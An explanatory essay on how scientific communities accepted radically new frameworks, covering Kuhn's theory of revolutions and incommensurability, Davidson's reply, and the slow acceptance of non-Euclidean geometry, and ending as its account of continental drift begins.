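# How scientific communities came to accept radically new conceptual frameworks, and what this suggests about learning from superhuman AI

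## What does it mean to accept a radically new conceptual framework?

A conceptual framework is the set of basic concepts, assumptions and standards that a field uses to describe its subject and judge answers. Scientists usually work within a framework and extend what it covers. In rare cases, they have replaced the framework itself: mathematicians gave up the belief that Euclid's geometry was the only possible one, geologists came to accept that continents move, and physicists replaced classical mechanics with quantum mechanics at the scale of atoms. Historians, philosophers and psychologists have studied how such changes happen, how long they take and why some experts never make them. The subject now matters in practice because some AI systems are superhuman, meaning that they outperform the best human experts in their domain, and people may have to learn ideas from them that no human worked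 out first.

Astronomy shows the difference between adding a fact and changing a concept. Astronomers using standard instruments found twenty asteroids in the first half of the nineteenth century, according to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) by the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. Each discovery added to a list but left the rest of astronomy much as it was. The system that Nicolaus Copernicus proposed in 1543, by contrast, changed the concept of a planet. In Ptolemy's older astronomy, the Earth was at rest in the centre and a planet was a body that wandered against the fixed stars, so the Sun and the Moon were planets and the Earth was not. In the Copernican system, the Earth is a planet, the Sun is a star and the Moon is a satellite. Astronomers who accepted this system had to reclassify familiar bodies and change their ideas of motion and rest.

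### Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions

Kuhn called a framework a "paradigm". He used the word loosely, but in its narrower sense it meant a model piece of research, such as Antoine Lavoisier's use of the balance in chemistry, from which students learn what good problems and solutions look like. He called most research "normal science". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* likens it to doing a crossword, because the researcher expects the puzzle to have a solution, knows roughly what sort of solution it will be, and thinks success depends mainly on his own skill.

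On Kuhn's account, scientists in practice set aside anomalies, the results that don't fit their theory, or explain them away. He was arguing mainly against the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that one reproducible anomaly is enough to refute a theory. Kuhn replied that no theory has ever fitted all the facts, so Popper's rule would require scientists to reject every theory at all times. A crisis comes when researchers lose confidence that the old methods will work, either because troublesome anomalies have accumulated or because one of them undermines something that everyday work relies on, such as a common instrument. Even then, researchers reject the old framework only when they accept another, after comparing both with nature and with each other.

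A community that accepts a new framework usually loses some of the old one's explanations. Chemists who believed in phlogiston, a substance they thought burning bodies gave off, could explain why the metals resemble one another so closely. Lavoisier's followers could not explain the resemblance, and for much of the nineteenth century they did not ask about it. Chemists took up such questions again in the twentieth century. Kuhn still thought that revolutions bring progress, because the new framework solves more puzzles overall.

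Kuhn compared accepting a new framework to a religious conversion, calling it "a conversion experience that cannot be forced". A proof works only between people who agree on premises and rules, and in a revolution people disagree about both. The new concepts also depend on one another, so they are hard to accept one at a time. Kuhn likened the change to the switch between seeing a duck and seeing a rabbit in the same drawing, which happens all at once or not at all, though "not necessarily in an instant".

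Many philosophers took this to mean that scientists choose theories irrationally. Kuhn denied this in a 1969 postscript. He wrote that there are good reasons for preferring a theory, such as accuracy, simplicity and fruitfulness, but that two competent people can weigh them differently without either making a mistake. He also thought that once enough arguments have accumulated and enough challenges have been met, only stubbornness can explain further resistance. Before that point he sympathized with those who resisted, because their trust that the old framework will solve its remaining puzzles is the same trust that makes detailed research possible. In discussing this resistance, he quoted the physicist Max Planck's remark, now known as Planck's principle, that a new truth wins because its opponents die.

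### Three forms of incommensurability

In 1962, Kuhn and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend both described successive frameworks as incommensurable, a term from geometry. The side and the diagonal of a square are incommensurable because their ratio, √2, is not a ratio of whole numbers, so no unit of length, however small, fits a whole number of times into both. We can still compare them, since the diagonal is about 41 per cent longer. Kuhn insisted that people can also compare incommensurable frameworks, even though no common language or standard can express both without loss.

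Of these forms, Kuhn eventually worked out differences of meaning most carefully. Words such as "planet", "element" and "gold" sort things into kinds. He argued in *The Road Since Structure* (1990) that within one framework, two kinds cannot share members unless one contains the other. All dogs are mammals, for example, and no dog is a cat. Ptolemy and Copernicus both counted Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn as planets, but Ptolemy also included the Sun and the Moon, while Copernicus included the Earth. Their two kinds therefore overlap without either containing the other. Because Ptolemaic astronomers counted the Sun as a planet, they would have taken the claim that planets travel around the Sun to imply that the Sun travels around itself.

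He had to redesign the classification. If he had only added a second word for Copernican planets, Mars would have belonged to two kinds that obey different laws, and he would have had conflicting expectations about the same body. *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* (Oberheim and Hoyningen-Huene, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2024) explains this problem for such cases in general.

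Conceptual frameworks can differ in their standards for explanation as well as in the meanings of their terms. Many early readers of Isaac Newton rejected his theory of gravity because it gave no cause for the attraction between bodies, and followers of Aristotle and Descartes expected any theory of motion to supply one. After physicists accepted Newton's theory, they stopped treating the missing mechanism as a fault. Coulomb's law of electrical attraction also lacked a mechanism, but its similarity to Newton's equation counted in its favour. A physicist of 1690 and one of 1790 could have agreed on every measurement and still disagreed about whether Newton had explained gravity.

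Kuhn's remaining claim is about perception, and his best example is Uranus. On at least seventeen occasions between 1690 and 1781, astronomers recorded a star where Uranus must have been. One of them saw it on four successive nights in 1769 without noticing that it moved. William Herschel, using a better telescope, noticed first that it had a disk and then that it moved, and announced that he had found a comet. After several months of failed attempts to fit a comet's orbit to it, another astronomer, Lexell, suggested that it was a planet. Kuhn compared this to an experiment in which people looked briefly at trick playing cards, such as a black five of hearts, and saw ordinary cards until they learned that odd ones existed.

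This is the weakest of Kuhn's claims. Herschel's telescope plainly accounts for part of what Kuhn attributes to a change of categories. Kuhn conceded that the card experiments were only suggestive, because the psychologist knows which card the subject is looking at, whereas nobody has such independent knowledge of what a scientist is looking at. The encyclopedia's entry on Kuhn finds some of his other examples stretched, including the statement that Lavoisier saw oxygen where Joseph Priestley, who believed in phlogiston, saw "dephlogisticated air". It seems safer to say that training affects what observers notice and how they interpret it.

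### Learning a framework as a second language

People can learn to understand a framework whose words don't match those of their own. Kuhn did this with an older framework when he read Aristotle on motion as a physics graduate student in the 1940s. He found passages that looked like nonsense, which was odd for such an able writer. He had been reading "motion" as change of place, but the Greek word *kinesis*, as Aristotle used it, also covered growth, alteration, and coming into being and passing away. Once he read the word with this broader meaning, the text suddenly made sense to him, though he did not become an Aristotelian.

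Kuhn at first described this recovery of old meanings as a kind of translation, but he later took that back. *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1983) argues that historians can and must interpret an old theory, but that they cannot translate it and do not need to. By 1990 he was saying that the process "produces bilinguals, not translators". His example was the sentence "the cat sat on the mat". French divides floor coverings differently, with *tapis*, *paillasson* and *carpette* among the possibilities, so no single French sentence is true in exactly the cases where the English one is. A French speaker can still learn what "mat" means by learning English. Bilingual speakers must always remember which community they are talking to. The two vocabularies must also agree over most of their range, or the learner has nowhere to begin.

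In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that the whole picture made no sense. He first considered the extreme case of a language that nobody could translate into ours. To count as a rival scheme rather than noise, it would have to be largely true yet untranslatable. But he thought we understand what it is for a foreign sentence to be true only by translating it. We say that "*Schnee ist weiss*" is true if and only if snow is white, and "snow is white" is our translation of the German. Without a translation, the claim that the alien sentences are true has no content.

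Davidson then turned to partial failure of translation. Suppose a companion points at a ketch and calls it a yawl (the two boats differ in where the smaller mast stands). Your companion has either misjudged the boat or uses the word differently, and you can decide which only by assuming that he is right about most other things. Interpretation always rests on this assumed agreement. Where some disagreement remains, Davidson saw no principle that could settle whether the two people differ in their concepts or their beliefs. He observed that Kuhn was brilliant at describing old science in "our post-revolutionary idiom", and that perhaps Kuhn's scientists were "only words apart" rather than in different worlds.

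*In defence of untranslatability* (Sankey, 1990) answers much of Davidson's objection. Davidson argued against the idea that whole languages could be untranslatable into each other, whereas Kuhn's claim concerns small clusters of interdefined terms within a language that both sides mostly share. We can explain in ordinary English what Ptolemy's followers meant by "planet" and show that no Copernican term has the same meaning. Understanding also doesn't depend on translation, since children learn a first language without having another to translate it into.

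Davidson's point about partial failure still seems to hold after the reply, because nobody has a sharp test for when a changed belief becomes a changed concept. This is a problem for a philosopher who wants to count conceptual schemes. It matters less to a historian, since learning to think like a Copernican takes the same work whether we call it a change of belief or a change of concept. The two men also agree more than their rhetoric suggests, since both hold that any understanding requires a lot of common ground.

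### Assent, working use and understanding

Kuhn learned Aristotle's physics without believing it, so accepting a framework must involve more than being able to follow it. We need to distinguish assent, working use and understanding. Assent is judging that a framework or result is correct. Working use is being able to solve problems with it. Understanding is being able to explain why a result holds, apply it to new cases and say where it fails.

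A person can assent to a new theory, put it to working use, or understand it without doing the other two. Imagine three people around 1620 who all know of Copernicus's theory. A merchant has seen the phases of Venus through a telescope and is convinced that the planets circle the Sun, but he can't calculate where Mars will be next month or explain why it sometimes appears to move backwards. An almanac-maker calculates the position of Mars from tables based on Copernicus's models, but he regards the moving Earth as a convenient fiction and can't say why the method works. A philosopher understands the theory better than either of them, though he has never computed a planet's position. He can explain that Mars seems to reverse when the Earth overtakes it. He also reasons that if the Earth moves, the nearer stars should shift slightly over the year, and he rejects the theory because nobody has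 detected such a shift.

These people are invented, but Kuhn described real counterparts in his postscript. He wrote that many physicists who first met relativity or quantum mechanics in middle age were fully persuaded but never at home in the new theory. They could use it only as foreigners, depending on colleagues for whom it was native. Newcomers to a field, by contrast, sometimes see that a rival group gets results, cannot tell how, conclude that the group must be right and set out to learn. Kuhn gave no names or numbers here, so this is a historian's informed impression. He added that people cannot simply decide to be at home in a framework; it happens as they learn, and they notice afterwards.

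The distinction affects what counts as evidence. Opinion surveys measure assent, and papers that calculate with a theory show working use. Neither shows whether scientists could explain the theory or find its limits.

### Why "how long did it take?" has no single answer

Acceptance also takes time, in two phases. The waiting phase runs from a framework's first publication until many experts take it seriously. The spreading phase runs from then until most active experts accept it. A framework can spend decades in the first phase and only a few years in the second, which the total time alone would not show.

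Kuhn's own figures for how long acceptance took vary a good deal. Copernicus made few converts for almost a century after his death in 1543. Newton's work was not generally accepted, particularly on the Continent, until more than fifty years after the *Principia* appeared in 1687. Most of Lavoisier's contemporaries concluded within a decade that his chemistry fitted the facts better than Priestley's. Three things need to be specified before these figures can be compared.

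The start of a new conceptual framework is hard to date. Galileo looked at a weight swinging on a string and saw a pendulum, where Aristotle's followers had seen a body falling with difficulty. But Nicole Oresme had sketched a similar analysis in the fourteenth century, so the idea can be dated from either man, more than two hundred years apart. Kuhn later compared revolutions to the formation of new species, which biologists recognise only some time afterward and even then cannot date exactly.

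The date of acceptance also depends on which community is counted. The telescope, which came into astronomical use around 1610, won Copernicus many converts, but especially among people who were not astronomers. The accuracy of Johannes Kepler's Rudolphine Tables, published in 1627, weighed heavily with astronomers. Counting from 1543, when Copernicus published his theory, a turning point came after about 67 years for non-astronomers and 84 for astronomers.

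The end of the acceptance period is the hardest point to date. Chemists accepted John Dalton's atomic theory while much of the evidence was still against it. Joseph Proust, a fine experimenter, had measured the two oxides of copper and found an oxygen ratio of 1.47 to 1, where Dalton's theory required 2 to 1. It took almost another generation for the measurements to agree with the theory, so the date when chemists assented to it would be well before the date when it worked well. Requiring unanimity would also be a problem, because a single long-lived opponent could delay the end date by decades. Priestley, for example, never accepted the oxygen theory. Acceptance by most active experts in a named field is a more usable end point, provided that the historian also says whether acceptance means assent, working use or understanding.

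## How did mathematicians come to accept non-Euclidean geometry?

The different kinds of acceptance are easy to separate in the case of non-Euclidean geometry because they came at very different times. Giovanni Saccheri proved many of its theorems in 1733 while believing it was false. Nikolai Lobachevsky and János Bolyai published it as a geometry in its own right around 1830, and almost nobody responded for more than thirty years. Most mathematicians came to accept that it was sound between about 1870 and 1890. Physicists did not build an accepted theory of space on anything like it until general relativity in 1915.

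### The parallel postulate

Around 300 BC, Euclid based his geometry on five postulates. The first is that one can draw a straight line from any point to any other. The fifth is much more complicated. Suppose a straight line crosses two others, and the interior angles on one side add up to less than two right angles. Euclid assumed that the two lines, if extended far enough, will meet on that side. Given his other assumptions, this is equivalent to assuming that through a point outside a line there is exactly one parallel to it.

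But the meeting point can be very far away. If the crossing segment is one metre long and the two angles are 90° and 89.9999°, the lines should meet about 573 kilometres away, and nobody can see that they must. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nineteenth Century Geometry*, the philosopher Roberto Torretti compares this with a hyperbola, which approaches its asymptote forever without touching it.

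Many mathematicians therefore tried to prove the postulate from the others. John Wallis derived it in 1665 from the assumption that one can enlarge a triangle without changing its shape, but that assumption needed a proof too. In 1796, Pierre-Simon Laplace thought that an assumption like Wallis's was a more natural starting point than Euclid's postulate, but added that nobody could doubt the postulate anyway. Immanuel Kant had made Euclid's geometry his model of knowledge that is certain and does not depend on experience. Around 1800, mathematicians knew that a proof was missing, but hardly anyone questioned whether the postulate was true.

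Denying it changes a good deal. Through a point outside a line there are now infinitely many lines that never meet it. The angles of a triangle add up to less than 180°, and the shortfall is proportional to the triangle's area. If we choose the unit of length so that the curvature of the space, a measure of how far it departs from flatness, is −1, the rule is simply

area = π − (A + B + C),

with the angles in radians. A triangle with three angles of 45° has an area of π/4, or about 0.79, and no triangle can have an area larger than π, however long its sides. Rectangles do not exist. Nor do scale copies, since a larger triangle has smaller angles, so the assumption that Wallis and Laplace found natural is exactly what fails. In a small triangle the shortfall is too slight to measure, which is why everyday experience cannot settle the matter.

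### Saccheri, Gauss, Lobachevsky and Bolyai

The Jesuit Girolamo Saccheri assumed that Euclid's parallel postulate was false and looked for a contradiction. After a long series of correct deductions, he reached a result that he called "repugnant to the nature of the straight line" and declared Euclid vindicated. But his idea of what a straight line could do came from Euclid, so his last step assumed what he was trying to prove. He had learned to work with the new geometry to a fair extent without accepting it.

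Carl Friedrich Gauss, the leading mathematician in Germany, worked on the question from the 1790s but published nothing about it. In 1818 a law professor, F. K. Schweikart, sent him an account of a non-Euclidean geometry, and Gauss accepted it privately. Torretti attributes his silence to fear of scandal, and Gauss told a friend that he dreaded the outcry of the "Boeotians", a Greek people with a reputation for stupidity. Fear may not fully explain it. The historian Jeremy Gray points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Geometry* that Gauss never described a three-dimensional version, which left open the possibility that the plane version was a formal oddity.

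Nikolai Lobachevsky, a professor at Kazan in Russia, submitted a manuscript on the subject to his university in 1826. His three appointed reviewers never reported. He published the theory in the university's general magazine in 1829–30, by which time he was rector. He had an interesting reason for believing it consistent. On a sphere of radius R, a right-angled triangle with short sides a and b and long side c obeys the formula

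cos(c/R) = cos(a/R) · cos(b/R).

If we replace R by √−1 · R, the cosines turn into hyperbolic cosines and the formula becomes

cosh(c/R) = cosh(a/R) · cosh(b/R),

which is the corresponding law in Lobachevsky's geometry. For triangles much smaller than R, both formulas reduce to Pythagoras's theorem. Lobachevsky argued that a contradiction in his geometry would therefore show up in ordinary spherical trigonometry as well. Specialists still dispute whether this counts as a proof in the modern sense, according to Rodin (2026), in *Lobachevsky's Views of Geometry*.

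János Bolyai, a Hungarian army officer, found the same geometry independently and published it in 1832 as an appendix to a textbook by his father, Farkas. Farkas sent it to Gauss, an old friend. Gauss called János a genius in a letter to someone else, but he told Farkas that praising the work would mean praising himself, since he had been thinking along the same lines for thirty or thirty-five years. The reply helped to estrange father and son and convinced János that there was no point in publishing again, as Gray's chapter *Publication and Non-Reception up to 1855* (2010) recounts.

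### Thirty years without a response

Lobachevsky's work had a few readers, most of them hostile. The St Petersburg academician Mikhail Ostrogradsky reported in 1832 that he didn't understand most of it and that the small part he understood was wrong. In 1834 an anonymous reviewer suggested that "Caricature of Geometry" would have been a better title.

Lobachevsky's obscure writing partly explains the poor reception of his geometry, as does his publishing in Russian in a provincial magazine. Rodin is not surprised that Ostrogradsky could not decipher a text with no stated axioms or separate theorems and with large gaps in the calculations. But Lobachevsky also published an article in French in a leading German journal in 1837 and a short book in German in 1840. Gauss found the book much more concise and precise than the earlier works. Language and style therefore cannot explain why it received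 an anonymous bad review in Berlin and then very little public attention for a quarter of a century.

Gauss had read Lobachevsky's book by January 1841 and had him elected to the Göttingen Royal Society of Sciences in 1842, but he said nothing in public about the geometry itself. He was the person best placed to make it convincing. He had shown in the 1820s how to measure the curvature of a surface from within, and his notes from the early 1840s connect the new plane geometry with surfaces of constant negative curvature. Ferdinand Minding had described such a surface in print in the 1830s without seeing any connection to the new geometry. Most of the material for the interpretation that later won mathematicians over thus existed by about 1842, but Eugenio Beltrami did not publish that interpretation until 1868.

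### How the wait ended

Gauss's correspondence with the astronomer Heinrich Christian Schumacher was published between 1860 and 1865, after Gauss's death in 1855. Readers learned that Gauss, the most admired mathematician of the age, had believed in a geometry without the parallel postulate and thought highly of Lobachevsky. Voelke (2024), in *La thèse de Louis Gérard sur la géométrie non euclidienne (1892)*, credits these letters with the rediscovery of both Lobachevsky and Bolyai.

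Translations followed quickly. Jules Hoüel translated Lobachevsky into French in 1866 and Bolyai in 1867, and later translated Beltrami, Riemann and Helmholtz. Giuseppe Battaglini did similar work in Italy, and Richard Baltzer spread the ideas in Germany. *Hyperbolic Geometry and Distance Functions on Discrete Groups* (2007) also mentions an 1865 English commentary on Lobachevsky by Arthur Cayley, and judges that geometers across Europe knew the work by 1870. The waiting phase therefore lasted about 37 years, from 1829 to 1866.

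At almost the same moment, Bernhard Riemann's 1854 lecture appeared in print, a year after his death. Riemann started from Gauss's discovery that one can find the curvature of a surface from distances measured within the surface alone. A sheet of paper rolled into a cylinder still has zero curvature in this sense, because rolling it changes no distance on the sheet. Riemann extended the idea to any number of dimensions. He treated a space as a set of points with coordinates and a formula for the distance between neighbouring points, and different formulas gave different geometries. Euclid's was the one with zero curvature everywhere, and mathematicians could define the others without starting from Euclid's and justifying a departure from it.

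In 1868, Hermann von Helmholtz, a physicist and physiologist with a large public following, argued that we learn geometry from the behaviour of rigid bodies, and asked which geometries allow a body to move without changing its shape. He overlooked Lobachevsky's geometry until Beltrami wrote to point it out. Helmholtz agreed and wrote another essay in 1870. He also reviewed Riemann's lecture for English readers and told them that Euclid's axioms "are no necessary truths", according to Science in the Nineteenth-Century Periodical's *Review of On the Hypotheses Upon Which Geometry is Based*.

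### Beltrami's disc

Beltrami, a professor at Bologna, gave mathematicians something they could check. He took the usual formula for distances on a flat map of the sphere and altered it so that it applied only inside a disc of radius 1, as Gray explains in *Beltrami, Klein, and the Acceptance of Non-Euclidean Geometry* (2007). The points inside the disc stand for the whole of Lobachevsky's plane. The chords of the disc, without their endpoints, stand for its straight lines. Distances are not those of an ordinary ruler. Along a radius, a short step dr at distance r from the centre counts as

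dr / (1 − r²),

so a step at r = 0.99 counts about fifty times as much as the same step at the centre. If we add up the steps from the centre to radius r, we get

distance = artanh(r) = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)].

This distance is 0.55 at r = 0.5 and 2.65 at r = 0.99, and it grows without limit as r approaches 1. A traveller who walks outwards from the centre in steps of length 1 reaches radius 0.76, then 0.96, then 0.995, and never arrives at the edge, so the plane is infinite to anyone living in it.

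We can see the many parallels in the picture. If a chord's nearest point to the centre is at r = 0.5, its ends lie 60° to either side of that point, as seen from the centre. A chord through the centre therefore crosses it only if it points within 60° of that nearest point. The two chords through the centre that run exactly to its ends meet it only on the edge, which is not part of the plane, so they also miss it. If the first chord's nearest point is at r = 0.71 or beyond, two perpendicular lines through the centre can both miss it.

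The triangles behave as Lobachevsky said they would. One example is a right-angled triangle with its right angle at the centre and its other two corners at radius r. The last column gives the area that a right-angled triangle with short sides of the same length as this one's would have in Euclid's geometry.

| Radius r of the two outer corners | Length of each short side | Angle sum | Area | Euclidean area |
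|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 171.8° | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 1.47 | 137.1° | 0.75 | 1.08 |
| 0.99 | 2.65 | 106.1° | 1.29 | 3.50 |

In each row the area equals π minus the angle sum in radians.

The disc also shows that if Euclid's geometry is consistent, the old search for a contradiction in Lobachevsky's could never have succeeded. Replacing "straight line" with "chord" and "distance" with the new length formula turns any statement in Lobachevsky's geometry into a statement in Euclid's geometry about a circle. Under this translation, all of Euclid's axioms hold except the parallel postulate. Two points still determine one chord, for instance, and one can move a figure around the disc without changing its new lengths. If someone derived a contradiction in Lobachevsky's geometry, translating the proof line by line would therefore give a contradiction in Euclid's.

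It follows that nobody can prove the parallel postulate from Euclid's other axioms, since such a proof would also work inside the disc, where the postulate is false. This explained why attempts to prove it had failed for more than two thousand years. Henri Poincaré made the argument explicit in 1891 with what he called a dictionary between the two geometries.

Beltrami was more cautious and saw the new plane geometry as part of Euclid's, the geometry of a curved surface that he named the pseudosphere. At first he also held that the three-dimensional version had no "real substratum", as *Functionalism as a Species of Reduction* (2020) describes. His 1868 letters, quoted in Halsted's *Eugenio Beltrami* (1902), show him dropping the latter view as he read Riemann. The paper that did most for the new geometry thus presented its plane version as part of Euclid's. Putting it in familiar terms made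 it easier to accept but also hid how much had changed.

The pseudosphere was the weak part of Beltrami's work. Helmholtz, Felix Klein and Angelo Genocchi all doubted that any surface in ordinary space could represent the whole of Lobachevsky's plane, and David Hilbert proved in 1901 that no regular surface can. This objection didn't apply to the disc, because it is a map with a distance formula and doesn't depend on a surface in ordinary space.

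### Klein's contribution

In 1871 Klein connected the new geometry with projective geometry, which was then the most fashionable branch of the subject and studies the properties of a figure that survive projection from one plane onto another. Projection changes lengths but preserves the cross-ratio, a certain ratio formed from four points on a line. Cayley had used the cross-ratio to define Euclidean distance. Klein took two points inside a conic and the two points where the line through them meets the curve, and defined the distance between the first two as a constant times the logarithm of the cross-ratio of all four. For the centre of the disc and a point at radius r, the cross-ratio is (1 + r)/(1 − r), so with the constant set to ½ Klein's formula again gives artanh(r). *On Hilbert's fourth problem* (2013) notes that Klein recognized his model as one of Beltrami's, and that Beltrami had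 lacked the cross-ratio formula.

The construction gave Lobachevsky's geometry from one kind of conic, Euclid's from another, and, from a third, a geometry in which every two lines meet. Klein called these geometries hyperbolic, parabolic and elliptic, and mathematicians still use "hyperbolic" for Lobachevsky's. Lobachevsky's geometry, once considered heretical, was now one of three related geometries within a subject that geometers already practised.

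In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Torretti suggests that mathematicians would have kept non-Euclidean geometry as an odd curiosity if it had not found a place in projective geometry and in Riemann's differential geometry. He thinks this mattered more than its consistency. Gray, by contrast, writes that the discs of Riemann and Beltrami "swiftly persuaded" mathematicians that the new geometry made rigorous sense, and he credits Poincaré with making it useful elsewhere in mathematics in the 1880s. Its usefulness there is debatable. Hyperbolic geometry was supposed to have been crucial to Poincaré's work on what he called Fuchsian functions, but only three of the eight notes he published on them in early 1881 mention it, according to *Henri Poincaré and his "model" of hyperbolic geometry* (Nabonnand 2016). Poincaré said that it had guided his discoveries, but he made little use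 of it in the published proofs.

### Resistance

Some mathematicians still believed the parallel postulate could be proved after Beltrami had shown that it couldn't. In December 1869, a year after Beltrami published his disc model, Joseph Bertrand, one of the leaders of the Paris Academy of Sciences, presented and approved a supposed proof by Jules Carton. Others sent in their own. Beltrami found the flaw in Carton's proof, and Hoüel and Gaston Darboux used the affair to publicize the new geometry.

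Philosophers held out longer. Helmholtz had tried to answer the Kantians on their own terms by explaining how people might have come to know a non-Euclidean space in the way Kant thought we know Euclid's, but many were not persuaded. Some philosophers dismissed the new geometry as an exercise in logic that covertly changed the meaning of words such as "straight". Others accepted it as legitimate but argued that physicists already presuppose Euclid when they design and interpret their instruments. The first objection resembles Kuhn's later point that scientific revolutions change the meanings of words, although Kuhn did not think this discredited the newer theory.

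The logician Gottlob Frege accepted that non-Euclidean geometry was consistent without accepting that it was true. In 1884 he granted that one can deny an axiom of geometry without contradicting oneself, and concluded that geometry rests on intuition and not on logic alone. He argued in a later fragment, unpublished in his lifetime, that Euclidean and non-Euclidean geometry cannot both be true, and that the false one belongs with alchemy and astrology. Frege took the axioms to be statements about space, and if they are, he was right that at most one of the two geometries can be true.

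Cayley took a similar position in Britain. He had helped to publicize Lobachevsky and had supplied the idea behind Klein's formula, but he told the British Association in 1883 that the parallel axiom needed no proof because it was part of our notion of physical space. *Mathematical Visions* (1988), Joan Richards's history of geometry in Victorian England, connects such attitudes with geometry's place in British culture as the model of certain truth about the real world. In her view, a rival geometry threatened that status.

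British schools also defended Euclid, but mostly against reformers who wanted to replace his book with modern textbooks. The reformers founded an association in 1871 to improve geometry teaching. Charles Dodgson, the Oxford mathematician better known as Lewis Carroll, answered them in 1879 with a book defending Euclid, and Cambridge examiners required Euclid's order of proofs until 1903. The dispute shows how strong a hold Euclid had on education, but it is weak evidence of what teachers thought of Lobachevsky, because it was about how to teach the old geometry.

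The Kantian position weakened even among its defenders. In *An Essay on the Foundations of Geometry* (1897), Bertrand Russell argued that only projective geometry is known in advance of experience, and that experiment must decide between Euclid's metric geometry and Lobachevsky's. According to Richards in *Bertrand Russell's Essay on the Foundations of Geometry and the Cambridge mathematical tradition*, Russell believed for a time that he had settled the problems of geometry, but he soon abandoned the philosophy behind the book.

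### When did mathematicians accept it?

Sources differ by ten or fifteen years on when the spreading phase ended. D. E. Smith's survey *History of Modern Mathematics*, written around 1900 and available on Lit2Go, describes the theory as generally understood and accepted as legitimate since 1880. Voelke describes it as well established by the early 1890s, when Louis Gérard could write a Paris thesis on better foundations for it without having to argue that it was possible. University courses and textbooks spread from the 1890s. Smith's date probably marks when mathematicians accepted the theory, and the later dates mark when it had become routine. Depending on the date used, the spreading phase lasted about 14 to 25 years, in either case less than the waiting phase.

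Teaching lagged behind research, even in Bolyai's own country. *The reception of Bolyai's geometry in the Austro-Hungarian Empire* (Munkacsy, 2010) reports a course at Kolozsvár in 1891–92, taught by a professor whose family had happened to keep a copy of the 1832 book. The first lectures in Vienna explicitly on non-Euclidean geometry came in 1905.

Historians disagree more about what drove this sequence of events than about the sequence itself. Voelke starts with Gauss's letters, Gray stresses the mathematics of Riemann and Beltrami, and Richards focuses on what geometry meant to the people who resisted. *Hyperbolic Geometry and Distance Functions on Discrete Groups* emphasizes social distance, since Bolyai worked far from Paris, Berlin and Göttingen. These explanations are largely compatible. Hoüel was translating before Beltrami's paper appeared, so Beltrami's models cannot have started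 the revival, and Gauss's reputation probably did. But the praise in Gauss's letters was not proof, and doubters had no good reason to agree until they had the models.

### Acceptance as possible physics

Lobachevsky would have found it odd to judge a geometry by its consistency alone, because he wanted to bring geometry closer to the natural sciences. Rodin criticizes later mathematicians for treating him as a founder of the view that mathematics is independent of the physical world. In his first publication, Lobachevsky tried to test his geometry on a triangle formed by a star and two opposite positions of the Earth in its orbit. His data were unreliable and he made an arithmetical error of two orders of magnitude, but he correctly concluded that the observations could not distinguish his geometry from Euclid's.

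Poincaré argued that no observation could settle whether space is Euclidean. If astronomers found a huge triangle of light rays with angles adding up to less than 180°, they could say that space was non-Euclidean, or that space was Euclidean and the rays were curved. He expected them always to choose Euclidean geometry because it was more convenient. The Italian mathematician Federigo Enriques replied in 1906 that a force that bends everything alike and that nobody can vary or remove is not worth calling a force. If every experiment gave the same result, it would be more reasonable to attribute that result to space. Walter (1999), in *The Non-Euclidean Style of Minkowskian Relativity*, reports that no geometer backed Poincaré's extreme position, although later commentators have often described it as the dominant one.

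But physical applications remained rare. Walter counts more than two thousand titles on non-Euclidean and higher-dimensional geometry between 1890 and 1905, of which 49 dealt with motion or forces in non-Euclidean space. In 1907, Hermann Minkowski showed that velocities in Einstein's special theory of relativity obey hyperbolic geometry. Few physicists followed him. Mathematicians wrote 27 of the 30 articles on relativity that took this approach between 1908 and 1915.

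Einstein's general theory of relativity changed this in 1915, 86 years after Lobachevsky's first publication. Einstein explained gravity by the curvature of space and time, using Riemann's mathematics of spaces whose curvature can vary from place to place. Lobachevsky's space has the same curvature everywhere, so the theory did not show that we live in it. But it did make the geometry of the universe a matter for measurement, as Lobachevsky had wanted. The philosophers Hans Reichenbach, Moritz Schlick and Rudolf Carnap then built a new account of geometrical knowledge. It began by rejecting Kant's claim for Euclid, as Friedman explains in *Physics, Philosophy, and the Foundations of Geometry* (2002).

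## How did geologists come to accept that continents move?

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass, which he called Pangaea, and had since moved apart. Geologists were arguing about his theory within about a decade of its publication, whereas mathematicians had ignored Lobachevsky's geometry for more than thirty years. Most geologists rejected continental drift, and by the 1940s it had few supporters. Between 1966 and about 1970, however, nearly the whole profession came to accept that continents move.

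### The theories that Wegener challenged

Nineteenth-century geologists mostly explained mountains by contraction. They thought the Earth had begun hot and was shrinking as it cooled, and the Austrian geologist Eduard Suess compared it to a drying apple whose skin wrinkles. In his version, parts of the crust collapsed to form ocean floors, and land and sea floor could change places. India, Africa and South America could therefore once have been joined by land that later sank, which explained why they share fossils. Suess named this lost southern continent Gondwanaland, and the fossil fern *Glossopteris* was part of his case for it (O'Hara, 2018, *A Brief History of Geology*). In the United States, James Dwight Dana thought instead that continents and oceans had kept their places since the crust solidified.

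The historian Naomi Oreskes explains in *Continental Drift* that evidence had already undermined the contraction theory by the time Wegener wrote. Geologists mapping the Alps and the Appalachians found that folding had shortened the rock layers by hundreds of miles, far more than cooling could have caused. Physicists discovered that radioactive elements heat the Earth from within, so scientists could no longer assume that it was steadily cooling. Gravity measurements also showed that lighter material beneath mountains offsets their extra mass. The crust floats on denser rock, a condition called isostasy.

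Isostasy made Suess's sunken continents hard to believe, because a block of light continental rock can't sink into a denser layer and stay there. But the fossils indicated that animals and plants had once crossed between the continents. Wegener reconciled isostasy with the fossils by proposing that the continents had moved sideways. He also pointed out that the Earth's surface has two common heights, one for the continents and one for the deep sea floor. If land and sea floor were the same material pushed up or down, heights should cluster around a single average.

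Wegener also pointed out that the coastlines of Africa and South America fit together. Their rocks match too, and a folded mountain belt in South Africa roughly lines up with one in Argentina. Glaciers had left deposits in South Africa, South America, India and Australia at a time when the northern continents had a tropical climate. If the continents had always been where they are now, ice would have covered much of the southern hemisphere and reached into the tropics. Works in Progress' *On the origin of continents* (2026) adds that the oceans did not hold enough water for that much ice. On Wegener's map, the glaciated lands sat together near the South Pole.

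### Did geologists reject drift because it had no mechanism?

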